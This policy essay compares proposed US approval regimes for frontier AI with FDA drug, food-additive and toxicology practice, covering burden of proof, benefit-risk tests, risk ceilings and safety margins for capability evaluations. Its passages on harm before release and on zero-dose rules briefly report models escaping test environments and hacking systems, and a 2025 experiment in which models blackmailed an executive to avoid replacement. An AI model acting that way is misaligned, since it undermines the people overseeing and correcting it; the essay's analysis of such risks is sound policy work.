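The idea of drug-style approval for AI entered American politics well before these bills. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The study argued that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, should have to demonstrate safety to a regulator.

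Part of the argument is about who has the evidence. A developer knows how it trained a model, can test versions without safeguards, and sees early signs of trouble that outsiders don't. A regulator that must prove danger has to extract this information from a company that benefits from withholding it. If the developer must prove safety, withholding a study usually hurts its own application. (It may still hide a study with bad results, so the regulator also needs a way to find out which tests the company ran.)

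Timing gives the regulator a second advantage. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American research group AI Now Institute, found that the FDA has its greatest leverage before a product reaches the market. At that stage the company needs the agency's permission to sell, and each month of delay costs it sales. After release, the agency has to bring a case, and customers who depend on the product oppose its removal. An AI model may be impossible to remove. If its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with a copy can keep running it.

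AI Now also credited drug regulation with building a field of expertise. Companies that needed approval paid for trials, and the FDA and outside scientists learned from the results which trials were reliable. Supporters of an FDA for AI can therefore reply to the complaint that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe: requiring proof would create a large market for better tests.

I find nothing in drug history that guarantees this would work for AI.

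Congress required drug tests that scientists already knew how to do. Feeding the Massengill elixir to a few animals before its sale in 1937 would have exposed the poison, and by 1962 researchers had been running controlled trials of medicines for more than a decade. For some AI dangers, such as hidden misalignment, no such test exists, and a strict burden of proof might amount to a ban until someone invents one. Whether that ban would be a defect or the intended result depends on how bad one thinks the disaster would be.

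### Where approval fits badly

Carpenter, who wrote a standard history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They argue that a simple version of it would suit frontier AI poorly.

One difficulty is defining the product. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, whereas a developer or customer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions after approval. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by extending an emergency order to modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. But that rule extends a prohibition, and extending an approval in the same way would be much riskier, because a small amount of retraining can remove safeguards on which the approval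 depended.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. In the numerical example, experts could at least put the chance of disaster between 0.1% and 5%. For a kind of accident that has never happened, they may have no good basis for either figure. An approver would then have to choose which arguments to believe, and a developer could not know in advance what experiment would be enough to win approval.

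AI models can also harm people who don't use them. Drugs mostly injure the people who take them, so a trial that follows those people has a good chance of revealing common injuries. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, a trial that followed only the model's users would miss the victims. One company may also train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the result, so the law has to specify which of them must prove what. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

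### The cost of waiting

Critics of the FDA argue that the approval process also causes deaths, by delaying drugs that would have saved lives. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and they or their families can sue, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it existed. Officials therefore have reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, even if the delay kills more people.

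The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later work found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain over much the same period, though the decline was smaller, so the law probably explains only part of the fall. Critics also cite timolol, which the FDA approved in 1981 for survivors of heart attacks. By one estimate, such treatment could save at least 7,000 American lives a year, so each year of delay could have meant thousands of avoidable deaths. However, the main trial of timolol for this purpose had appeared only that spring. Practolol, a related drug that British doctors had used earlier, injured some patients' eyes and abdomens so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Faster approval of the whole class would probably have saved many people and injured others.

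The same argument applies to AI if models help scientists find treatments or programmers repair security flaws. In the numerical example, the argument is that 5 is too low a value for the release. If a critic could defend a value above 50, the release would be worthwhile across the whole range. A value of 20 would not be enough, because the break-even chance would be 2%, which is inside the range.

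Delaying a release also does less harm than refusing it. If every new model arrives six months late, users are always six months behind, but they still get the benefits. The delay can still be serious for a patient with three months to live, or for a company whose attackers already have a comparable model. A disaster on the scale the example assumes might never be reversed.

### Harm before release

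Requiring approval before sale has no effect on what happens before that point. Developers use new models internally to write software and do research, sometimes for months before the public can use them, and a model can escape its developer's control before it has any customers. In announcing the SAFE outline, Representative Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. In the example, if two of the five percentage points of risk came from internal use, blocking the release would still leave an expected loss of 20, four times what the release was worth.

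Requiring approval before sale might even increase this risk. A developer waiting for approval can keep using the model to build its successor, and has an incentive to do so if it cannot yet earn money from customers.

Drug law once had the same gap. While Kelsey was holding up the thalidomide application, Richardson-Merrell gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and they gave it to some 20,000 patients. Some of the children with birth defects in the United States were born to women who received the drug this way, even though it had not been approved for sale. Congress responded in 1962 by strengthening the FDA's control over human trials as well as sales. Today a company must send the agency its plans and earlier results before giving a new drug to people. It may generally begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. Trials usually start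 with a few dozen participants and grow as evidence accumulates.

So the objection defeats an approval requirement that applies only to sale, but not the whole drug model. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release. The SAFE draft would also require tests before internal deployment, and would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. The July FRONTIER Act would require no permission for internal use, but the Secretary could suspend that use by emergency order, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks that arise from it.

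Rules on a company's internal use of a model would be harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because a regulator can see that a model is on the market but not that it is running on the company's own servers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) favoured placing independent monitors within AI companies to evaluate and report risks. These monitors could reveal internal use even under a law that requires approval only for release.

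A rule for internal use also needs a starting point. A human trial begins with the first dose, but developers run a model many times during training, and they cannot test it for danger without running it. A blanket ban on unapproved use would prevent them from gathering the evidence that approval requires. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could be narrower, because the Secretary may restrict particular people, purposes or means of access. An order could let staff continue testing a model on an isolated network but forbid them to use it to build its successor.

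## Whether benefits may be set against the risk

In the numerical example, an AI release had 5 units of benefit to set against the chance of a disaster. A regulator applying the food additive standard would have to ignore that benefit, while a drug or device regulator would have to weigh it against the risk.

The FDA explained the food rule in 1996, when it approved olestra, a calorie-free fat substitute, for potato chips and other savoury snacks. According to FDA's *Food Additives Permitted for Direct Addition to Food for Human Consumption; Olestra* (1996), the maker, Procter & Gamble, did not have to show any benefit, "nor is FDA permitted to consider" one. Officials may consider whether an additive has its intended technical effect, but not whether that effect benefits the people who eat it. Even if olestra would spare some people obesity and heart disease, the agency could not weigh that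 against its risks.

The dispute therefore moved to what counts as harm. Olestra passes through the body almost unabsorbed. It gave some people cramps and loose stools, and it interfered with the absorption of some vitamins. One of the FDA's outside advisers, a toxicologist, said he would treat any undesirable effect as harmful. The agency held that an effect is harmful only if it affects health. It required a label warning about the cramps and made Procter & Gamble add vitamins A, D, E and K to make up for the losses. A drug company might have argued instead that losing weight was worth losing some vitamins.

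### Why food and medicine differ

Almost everyone eats food additives, including children and people who have no use for a fat substitute. Most don't know which additives they are eating, and no doctor checks whether an additive suits them. If an additive stays off the market, they can eat something else. A patient, by contrast, has an illness that will do harm if untreated. A prescriber can judge whether a drug suits the patient, and the patient can refuse it.

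The law applies this reasoning inconsistently. In *Regulating Carcinogens* (1978), the legal scholar Richard Merrill described food safety law as a patchwork that can lead to inconsistent treatment of comparable risks. For example, mould on peanuts produces aflatoxin, which causes liver cancer. The FDA tolerates up to 20 parts per billion because growers can't avoid it entirely and the statute lets the agency consider that. A chemical that seeps into food from its packaging gets no such allowance. Merrill wrote that "no weight may be accorded the economic benefits" of using it.

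Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows how much risk a drug regulator can accept for the sake of a drug's benefits. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and its makers suspended sales three months later because patients had developed a rare brain infection. Investigators confirmed three cases, two of them fatal, among roughly 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials. The FDA allowed sales to resume in June 2006.

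FDA reviewers now organise such decisions under four headings: the condition, the available treatments, the benefit, and the risk and how to manage it. They record the evidence and its uncertainties under each, then explain their judgement, usually without calculating a score. The framework is newer than the natalizumab decision but fits it well. Multiple sclerosis can leave people unable to walk, and the existing drugs failed many patients. In a two-year trial, natalizumab cut relapses by about two-thirds, and 17% of patients taking it had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29% on a placebo. The risk of the brain infection was about one in a thousand over 18 months.

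The drug carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a frequently fatal infection, which would be unacceptable in a food. The FDA took restrictions on the drug's use into account when it judged that the benefits justified this risk. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and every patient had to enrol. The FDA generally reserved it for people whose other treatments had failed, and told doctors not to combine it with other drugs that weaken the immune system. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse went through a checklist for early signs of infection.

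### The FRONTIER Act's test

As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would apply the medical approach to AI. The U.S. House text defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh that risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, licensed outside evaluators would use this benchmark for the largest developers.

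"Anticipated" sets a much lower standard than anything in drug law. Since 1962 a drug company has had to prove a benefit before the FDA will weigh it, whereas under this definition a developer could apparently rely on a forecast. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count or over what period, so they might include the developer's profits or gains to users abroad. Nor does it require a comparison with what people could already get from an older model, as the FDA's heading on available treatments would.

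The comparison also covers benefits more broadly than harms. Every anticipated benefit seems to count, however small, but harm counts only if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, as in California's SB 53, and only if it happens in one of several listed ways. The comparison would therefore include the time a model saved 100,000 office workers but leave out the losses from 100,000 separate frauds it helped criminals commit.

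Whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose a new model would bring $20 billion of benefits over its period of use, and that someone might use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million for each life, somewhat below the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion.

| Assumed chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Benefit minus loss |
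|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $100 billion | −$80 billion |

The model passes if the chance of such an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 and fails if it is 1 in 100. The break-even chance is 1 in 500. The FDA could cite three infections in 3,000 patients, but an expert who prefers one of these figures has no past cases to cite, because no one has observed such an epidemic.

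The definition's omissions can also change the result. If $15 billion of the $20 billion were sales taken from rivals with similar models, society would gain only $5 billion, and the model would fail the test even at a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a better model replaced it halfway through the period, the benefit would fall to $10 billion, equal to the expected loss. The danger might last longer than the benefit, because people could keep misusing the model for years if the developer had published its weights.

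Read literally, the test also lets a developer stop reducing risk too early. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 and another safeguard, costing $1 million, would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would prevent 900 expected deaths, but the test would not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. European device law instead requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

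Supporters of the bill regard its lack of detail as an advantage. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, while licensed evaluators could adapt. The evaluators would compete on their records, and the government could revoke the licence of one that did shoddy work. This is a good argument for leaving test methods out of the law, but a weaker one for leaving out whose benefits count, because that question isn't technical and won't change with the next model.

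Evaluators would also find it hard to build a track record of judging the risk of rare disasters. If an evaluator put the chance of an epidemic at 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in 100, there would still be no epidemic 99 times out of 100. Developers would choose their own licensed evaluator, and might prefer a lenient one.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis on whether to release a high-risk model. Its president, Brad Carson, argued for serious debate over whether labs with a strong incentive to release risky systems should make that decision. A drug company also wants to sell its product, but the FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks.

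### People who never agreed to the risk

Patients who took natalizumab after 2006 knew about the infection and stood to gain from the drug, but people killed in an AI-assisted epidemic might never have used the model or heard of it. Medicine occasionally faces this problem too.

Oral polio vaccine contained a live, weakened virus that a vaccinated child could pass to other people. Very rarely, the virus regained its strength and paralysed someone. By the 1980s the United States had eliminated natural polio but still had about eight vaccine-related cases a year, some in people infected by a vaccinated child. Officials accepted this for years because the vaccine also protected third parties by stopping epidemics. In 1986 Congress created a compensation scheme that covered people infected by someone else's vaccination. By 2000 the risk of imported polio had fallen and an injected vaccine that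 can't cause polio was available, so the country switched to it entirely that year.

With antibiotics, the harm to others is more diffuse. Each course may help the patient but slightly increase the chance that somebody else later catches a resistant infection. For human medicines, the FDA mostly responds with label advice to prescribe antibiotics only when bacteria are the proven or likely cause. It is stricter about antibiotics for food animals, where the people who eat the meat get none of the drug's medical benefit and did not choose to take it. In 2005 it withdrew approval for using enrofloxacin in poultry because resistant bacteria from treated birds were infecting people. For resistance that spreads through meat, the FDA asks whether there is a reasonable certainty of no harm to human health, which is essentially the food additive standard.

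Thalidomide is another case in which the patient's consent is not enough. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, knowing that it could cause severe birth defects. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception, and pharmacists could dispense no more than four weeks' supply at a time. These rules protect a third party by controlling what the patient does, and they work because hardly any patient wants the injury to happen. An AI developer can vet its users in a similar way, but the users it most needs to stop intend to cause harm and will lie to pass the vetting.

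A potential victim of AI misuse is in much the same position as someone who eats food containing an additive. Both are exposed to a risk without being asked, and neither has a prescriber who can intervene. The potential victim may still benefit from AI, for instance through a new medicine, as unvaccinated people benefited from the polio vaccine. That is a reason to count benefits against the risk, but only those that reach the people exposed to it.

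### A ceiling that benefits cannot raise

One alternative is to set a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Fifty is also the number of casualties in the FRONTIER Act. If the model in the calculation were used for a year, its 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic would be five times this limit, even though its benefits were twice the expected loss. The limit for a million deaths would presumably be much lower.

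The argument for a ceiling is partly about fairness, since the people who gain from a release may not be the people who die. It is also that small risks add up over many releases. If developers released 50 such models a year, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 5% in a year and 39% in ten years. Each model would pass the benefit test, and so would all of them together, since the benefits would be $1 trillion a year and the expected losses $500 billion. Someone who thinks a million deaths in one epidemic are worse than the same number spread over decades of ordinary accidents will find that result hard to accept. An epidemic on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments, and a price per life leaves out the effects of that.

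The argument for weighing benefits against risk is that refusing a release can also kill people. Suppose a different model has a 1-in-4,000 chance of causing the same epidemic, or 250 expected deaths, and would help researchers find treatments that save 5,000 lives. A ceiling of 1 in 5,000 would block it, and 4,750 more people would be expected to die. Supporters of the ceiling can reply that the 5,000 figure is a forecast by a company with something to sell, and that researchers would probably find the treatments a little later anyway. A regulator could count the benefit but require better evidence for it, as drug law does.

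Existing AI safety frameworks resemble ceilings on risk, but most lack the number a ceiling needs. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers usually define acceptable risk by capability thresholds rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's risk tolerances for not giving probabilities for such harms.

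*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that every developer would have to meet. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it would measure expected harm, which is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Restricting it to vetted users lowers the figure, while publishing the weights can raise it.

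This kind of threshold would let outsiders compare developers' limits, and it needs no estimate of benefits. It still needs a probability, so people whose estimates of the chance of disaster differ tenfold could still disagree about whether a model exceeds the limit. Damage is hard to estimate even for cybercrime, which happens every day. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for its total annual damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose their other inputs for illustration, and do not intend the calculation to settle release decisions by itself.

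A regulator can also combine a ceiling with weighing. British safety regulators reject risks above the limit in all but exceptional circumstances. Below it, they generally require a company to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Under that rule, the company would have to adopt the $1 million safeguard that prevents 900 expected deaths.

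For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. A legislature could still enact one, but nobody could yet show whether a capable model was above or below it. The threshold would therefore block almost every such model if developers had the burden of proof, and almost none if the government had it.

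## Tests on a stand-in, divided by a safety factor

Food regulators have set numerical limits on additives since the 1950s, although they rarely know what amount would harm a person. They find an amount that doesn't harm animals and divide it, usually by 100. The animals stand in for people, and the division allows for possible differences between the two. AI developers also use stand-ins. They have novices carry out a harmless laboratory exercise instead of making a weapon, and they have a model attack a practice network instead of a hospital. If developers could divide their results in the same way, a claim that a model falls short of a dangerous level would include a stated allowance for error.

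### From the animal study to the permitted amount

A company that wants approval for a new additive typically feeds it to several groups of rats, each at a different concentration, and gives another group plain feed. A long study lasts about two years, most of a rat's life. Pathologists then compare the groups, and the highest tested dose at which they see no harm is called the no-effect level.

Researchers have to convert the concentration in the feed into a daily dose per kilogram of the animal's body weight. For long rat studies in which nobody measured the dose directly, *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), recommends multiplying the concentration by 0.05. Feed with 1,000 mg of additive per kilogram therefore gives a rat about 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Suppose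 the rats on that feed stayed healthy, while those on the next dose up, 150 mg, developed liver damage. The no-effect level is then 50 mg, even if the damage begins at 140 mg.

The current American rule, eCFR's *Safety factors to be considered*, caps the permitted amount at one hundredth of the largest amount shown to be harmless to the animals, unless somebody submits evidence that justifies a different factor. The matching rule for colours, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety factors to be considered*, starts from the most susceptible species tested. In the example, dividing 50 mg by 100 gives a limit of 0.5 mg per kilogram a day. That is 30 mg a day for an adult of 60 kg, the standard weight that the World Health Organization uses, and 7.5 mg for a child of 15 kg.

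Regulators then compare this limit with how much of the additive people would eat, considering both average and heavy consumers. The FDA uses national food surveys, which let it estimate intake at the 90th percentile. EFSA may use the 95th. In an older FDA example, people who eat baked goods average about 140 g of them a day. Suppose heavy consumers eat twice that, and the company wants to put 100 mg of the additive in each kilogram. An adult who eats 280 g would get 28 mg, just under the limit of 30. A small child who eats 100 g would get 10 mg, which is over the child's limit of 7.5. The company would have to reduce the concentration to 75 mg per kilogram or leave the additive out of some foods.

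Children often determine the result because they eat more relative to their body weight, so EFSA sometimes uses toddlers as its reference group.

### Where the hundred came from

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the FDA, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) describe the figure as arbitrary in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. An expert committee of the United Nations' food and health agencies accepted it in 1957, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee expected the factor to cover several differences between people and test animals. People might be more sensitive than rats, there are far more of them, and many have illnesses that laboratory rats don't have. The factor was also expected to cover uncertainty about how much people ate and the possibility that one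 additive might make another more harmful.

Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, toxicologists came to explain the safety factor of 100 as ten times ten. One ten allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. The factor stayed the same but was now supposed to cover fewer things, since neither ten allowed for additives that act together. In 1981, international experts on pesticide residues decided that such mixtures did not require any change in method, partly because there was very little data on them.

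Later work split each factor of ten into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a substance and one for how its tissues react. The defaults are 4 and 2.5 for the difference between species, and about 3.2 each for differences among people. A company with good data on its own substance can replace the relevant default with a value based on that data. If it showed that people and rats clear the additive equally fast, the 4 would become 1, the overall factor would fall from 100 to 25, and the limit for a 60 kg adult would rise from 30 mg to 120 mg.

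These smaller factors are stated more precisely than the evidence supports. The toxicologist Andrew Renwick, who proposed the division, used data on a few medicines and sweeteners, and admitted that the data could support a factor of ten for the first component alone. He chose values that multiply to 100, and noted that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". Bennekou and colleagues kept the 100 in October 2026 but recommended that an international group re-examine its basis. EFSA can't easily change the number by itself because regulators worldwide use it.

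It is also unclear how much protection the factor provides. Martin and colleagues report that experts generally consider an extra risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million acceptable, but that nobody can say whether the permitted doses achieve this. I would call the factor a convention that lets regulators make consistent decisions without that knowledge, rather than a measurement of how different people are from rats.

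Regulators apply further factors when the evidence has a known gap. If the only study lasted 90 days, the European Chemicals Agency recommends dividing by another 2, and if it lasted 28 days, by another 6. With only a 28-day study, the adult limit in the example would fall from 30 mg to 5 mg.

A 1993 National Academies report found that regulators knew too little about how pesticides affect infants. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to apply an additional tenfold margin for infants and children, which normally brings the total safety factor to 1,000. The agency may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe for infants and children. Without such data, if the additive in the example were a pesticide residue, the limit for the 15 kg child would be 0.75 mg.

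### How a weak study can raise the limit

A smaller animal study is less likely to detect harm, so it tends to produce a higher no-effect level and therefore a higher permitted dose.

Suppose a dose damages the liver in 20% of rats, and untreated rats never have this damage. A study with 10 rats in each group might find 2 damaged livers among the treated rats and none among the others. Chance alone would put both in the treated group about 24% of the time, so a statistician would not count this as a clear effect. With 50 rats in each group, the expected result is 10 against none, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times. Researchers could therefore report the dose as harmless after the small study but not after the large one. Martin and colleagues note that in some cases the supposed no-effect level has been associated with effects as large as 25%.

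The benchmark dose largely corrects this. Instead of choosing one of the tested doses, toxicologists fit a curve through all the results and find the dose at which harm rises by a fixed amount, such as 10 percentage points. They then take the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. Suppose the curve reaches the 10-point mark at 60 mg per kilogram in both a large study and a small one. The large study's interval might extend down to 45 mg, and the small one's to 15. Dividing by 100 gives limits of 0.45 and 0.15 mg per kilogram. The company with the smaller study gets the lower limit, so it has a reason to pay for a larger one.

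An AI developer that reports a model's highest score is like the company with 10 rats. The less effort it puts into the test, the safer the model looks. A fixed safety factor would not change that, because it would be applied to a score that the lack of effort had already made more favourable. As with the benchmark dose, the allowance should be larger when the test is weaker.

### The rule that allows no dose

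Dividing by 100 assumes that a small enough dose does no harm. Toxicologists have traditionally not assumed this for cancer, since damage to a single cell might be enough to start a tumour. The Delaney clause, which forbids the FDA from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, therefore contains no safety factor. Congress added a similar clause for colour additives in 1960.

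In the 1980s the FDA tried to make an exception for very small risks. It approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for external use, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. A consumer group sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that these risks were trivial but ruled that the clause had no exception for them. According to the opinion, eating one peanut with the legal maximum of aflatoxin every 250 days would carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, which is 19,000 times the estimate for the orange dye.

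The clause applies to any additive that causes cancer in animals, even if a company can prove it harmless to people. Red No. 3, a bright cherry dye used in sweets, is an example. Male rats that ate large amounts developed thyroid tumours. The FDA says that the dye causes them through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in people, and that studies in people and other animals have not shown the effect. The agency ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990, but did not revoke its approval for food and swallowed medicines until January 2025, after a petition from consumer and health groups. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using it.

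The main advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to agree on a safe amount. Congress has not always thought this advantage enough to justify the rule. The 1996 law that added the tenfold factor for children also removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and held them to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead.

A legislature could write a similar rule for AI, such as that no developer may release a model that has attempted blackmail in a test. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers control of email in an invented company, where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and many of them did. Such a rule would have kept much of the industry's work off the market because of that one experiment, whatever it implied about ordinary use. Developers would have had good reason not to run such experiments. The Delaney clause has less of this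 problem, because a company can't get an additive approved without submitting animal studies. An AI rule would likewise need to specify which tests a developer must run and who decides whether a test was appropriate.

### Safety margins in AI rules and frameworks

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, requires developers who sign it to include a safety margin suited to the risk when they judge whether that risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people evade or disable. The hundredfold safety factor was meant to cover similar problems, but the code doesn't quantify its margin. It is stricter about the quality of the tests. Signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art,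 unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The companies' own frameworks mostly rely on early alarms, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Anthropic's early warning threshold. The margin is the distance between the alarm and the dangerous level. Companies set it by judgement, and no framework divides it into parts with a reason for each, as toxicologists do with their two factors of ten.

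Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closer. The company was to test a model each time its "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. Each test was meant to give warning while the danger was still a sixfold increase away, so a model that passed one test should not have become dangerous before the next. This was a real safety factor, and outsiders could check the reasoning behind it. But it depended on effective compute being a good guide to dangerous ability, and by 2025 models were improving a great deal through changes that hardly affected the size of the initial training.

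### How far a test can fall short

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. Poor elicitation, like testing on too few rats, can cause a test to miss a real danger. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 online commentary on that model's release, argued that outside evaluators with limited access might miss a dangerous ability that users would eventually bring out, since users have far more time and can use techniques invented later.

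Several studies suggest how large the gap is. In early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Letting them process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The extra tokens cost money but required no skill from the person running the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted the effect of better tools on a set of real software problems. It expected ordinary agents with little elicitation to solve 54% of them by the start of 2026, and the best agents to solve 87%.

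Further training can add more. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the ten-point gap between the first and last versions equals about eight and a half months of progress at the frontier.

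Not every case needs an allowance for further training. People who use a model through its developer's website can write better prompts and connect new tools, but usually only someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights can retrain it. An allowance for elicitation should therefore be larger for a model whose weights are public, much as the limit on an additive depends on which foods contain it.

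### An example with task lengths

Evaluators often describe an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time. In tests, its new model completes 8-hour tasks half the time, so it appears to be a factor of five below the threshold.

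The developer then makes two allowances. Better elicitation might double the length of task the model can handle, to 16 hours. New tools and further training might double it again, to 32 hours, before the next test. Since 32 is less than 40, the model passes.

Suppose the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of two. This is quite possible, because there are few very long test tasks and a handful of lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. If the true starting figure was 16 hours instead of 8, the same allowances give 64 hours, and the model fails. To pass with all three allowances, its measured figure would have to be 5 hours or less.

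The developer could reasonably object that everything is unlikely to go wrong at once, and toxicologists have had the same argument about multiplying their factors. Whether the objection holds depends on what each factor of two represents. Bennekou and colleagues distinguish default values, which are meant to be typical, from uncertainty factors, which tend to be cautious. Suppose the doublings for elicitation and later growth are typical, so that the best estimate is 32 hours. If there is a 1-in-20 chance that the true starting figure is more than double the measured one, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has about a 30% chance of exceeding 40 hours. If the three doublings are instead independent worst cases, each with a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded and no change as the most likely result, the combined allowance is only about 3.3, and the model would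 pass at about 27 hours.

Both calculations use a factor of two for the same three uncertainties, but they lead to opposite decisions for anyone who won't accept a 30% chance of being wrong. A developer that reports its margin therefore has to state whether each part is typical or cautious. I think the first reading is closer to the truth for elicitation and growth, because both nearly always raise a model's ability.

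The allowance for growth also depends on how often the developer tests. If ability doubles every four months, a twofold allowance lasts four months. A developer that waits eight months needs a fourfold allowance. In that time, the model in the example would reach 64 hours even if the developer had measured it perfectly. The growth rate can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, with the speedup starting around April 2024. An allowance based on the earlier rate would have run out in roughly half the expected time. Food toxicologists don't have this problem because an additive's toxicity doesn't increase between studies.

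### Whether AI has a dose

The example worked because hours, like milligrams, can be meaningfully divided. Eight hours is twice four, and zero hours means that the model can do nothing. Most measures of AI lack these properties.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard test of general knowledge, illustrates this. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Dividing GPT-4.1's score by a safety factor of two gives about 45%, roughly what GPT-3 scored five years earlier. Dividing it by 100 gives 0.9%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. In addition, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model, however capable, can legitimately score much above 93%.

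The Epoch index avoids the ceiling by adding harder benchmarks as models improve. But its zero is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. A developer could still subtract a margin from a dangerous score. Stopping 14 points short would leave about a year at the recent rate of progress.

Computing power has a true zero, and California's SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But each operation now produces more ability than it used to, so a limit in operations is like a limit in milligrams on a chemical that gets stronger every year. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

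Even a good scale is of limited use unless harm rises predictably along it. With most poisons, a higher dose does at least as much damage as a lower one, so a toxicologist who has seen liver damage at 150 mg can be fairly confident of seeing it at 300 mg. But an AI model that can complete 39 of the 40 steps in an attack may do no damage on its own, while one that can complete all 40 may do all of it. A twofold margin in task length could therefore protect against almost all of the danger or almost none.

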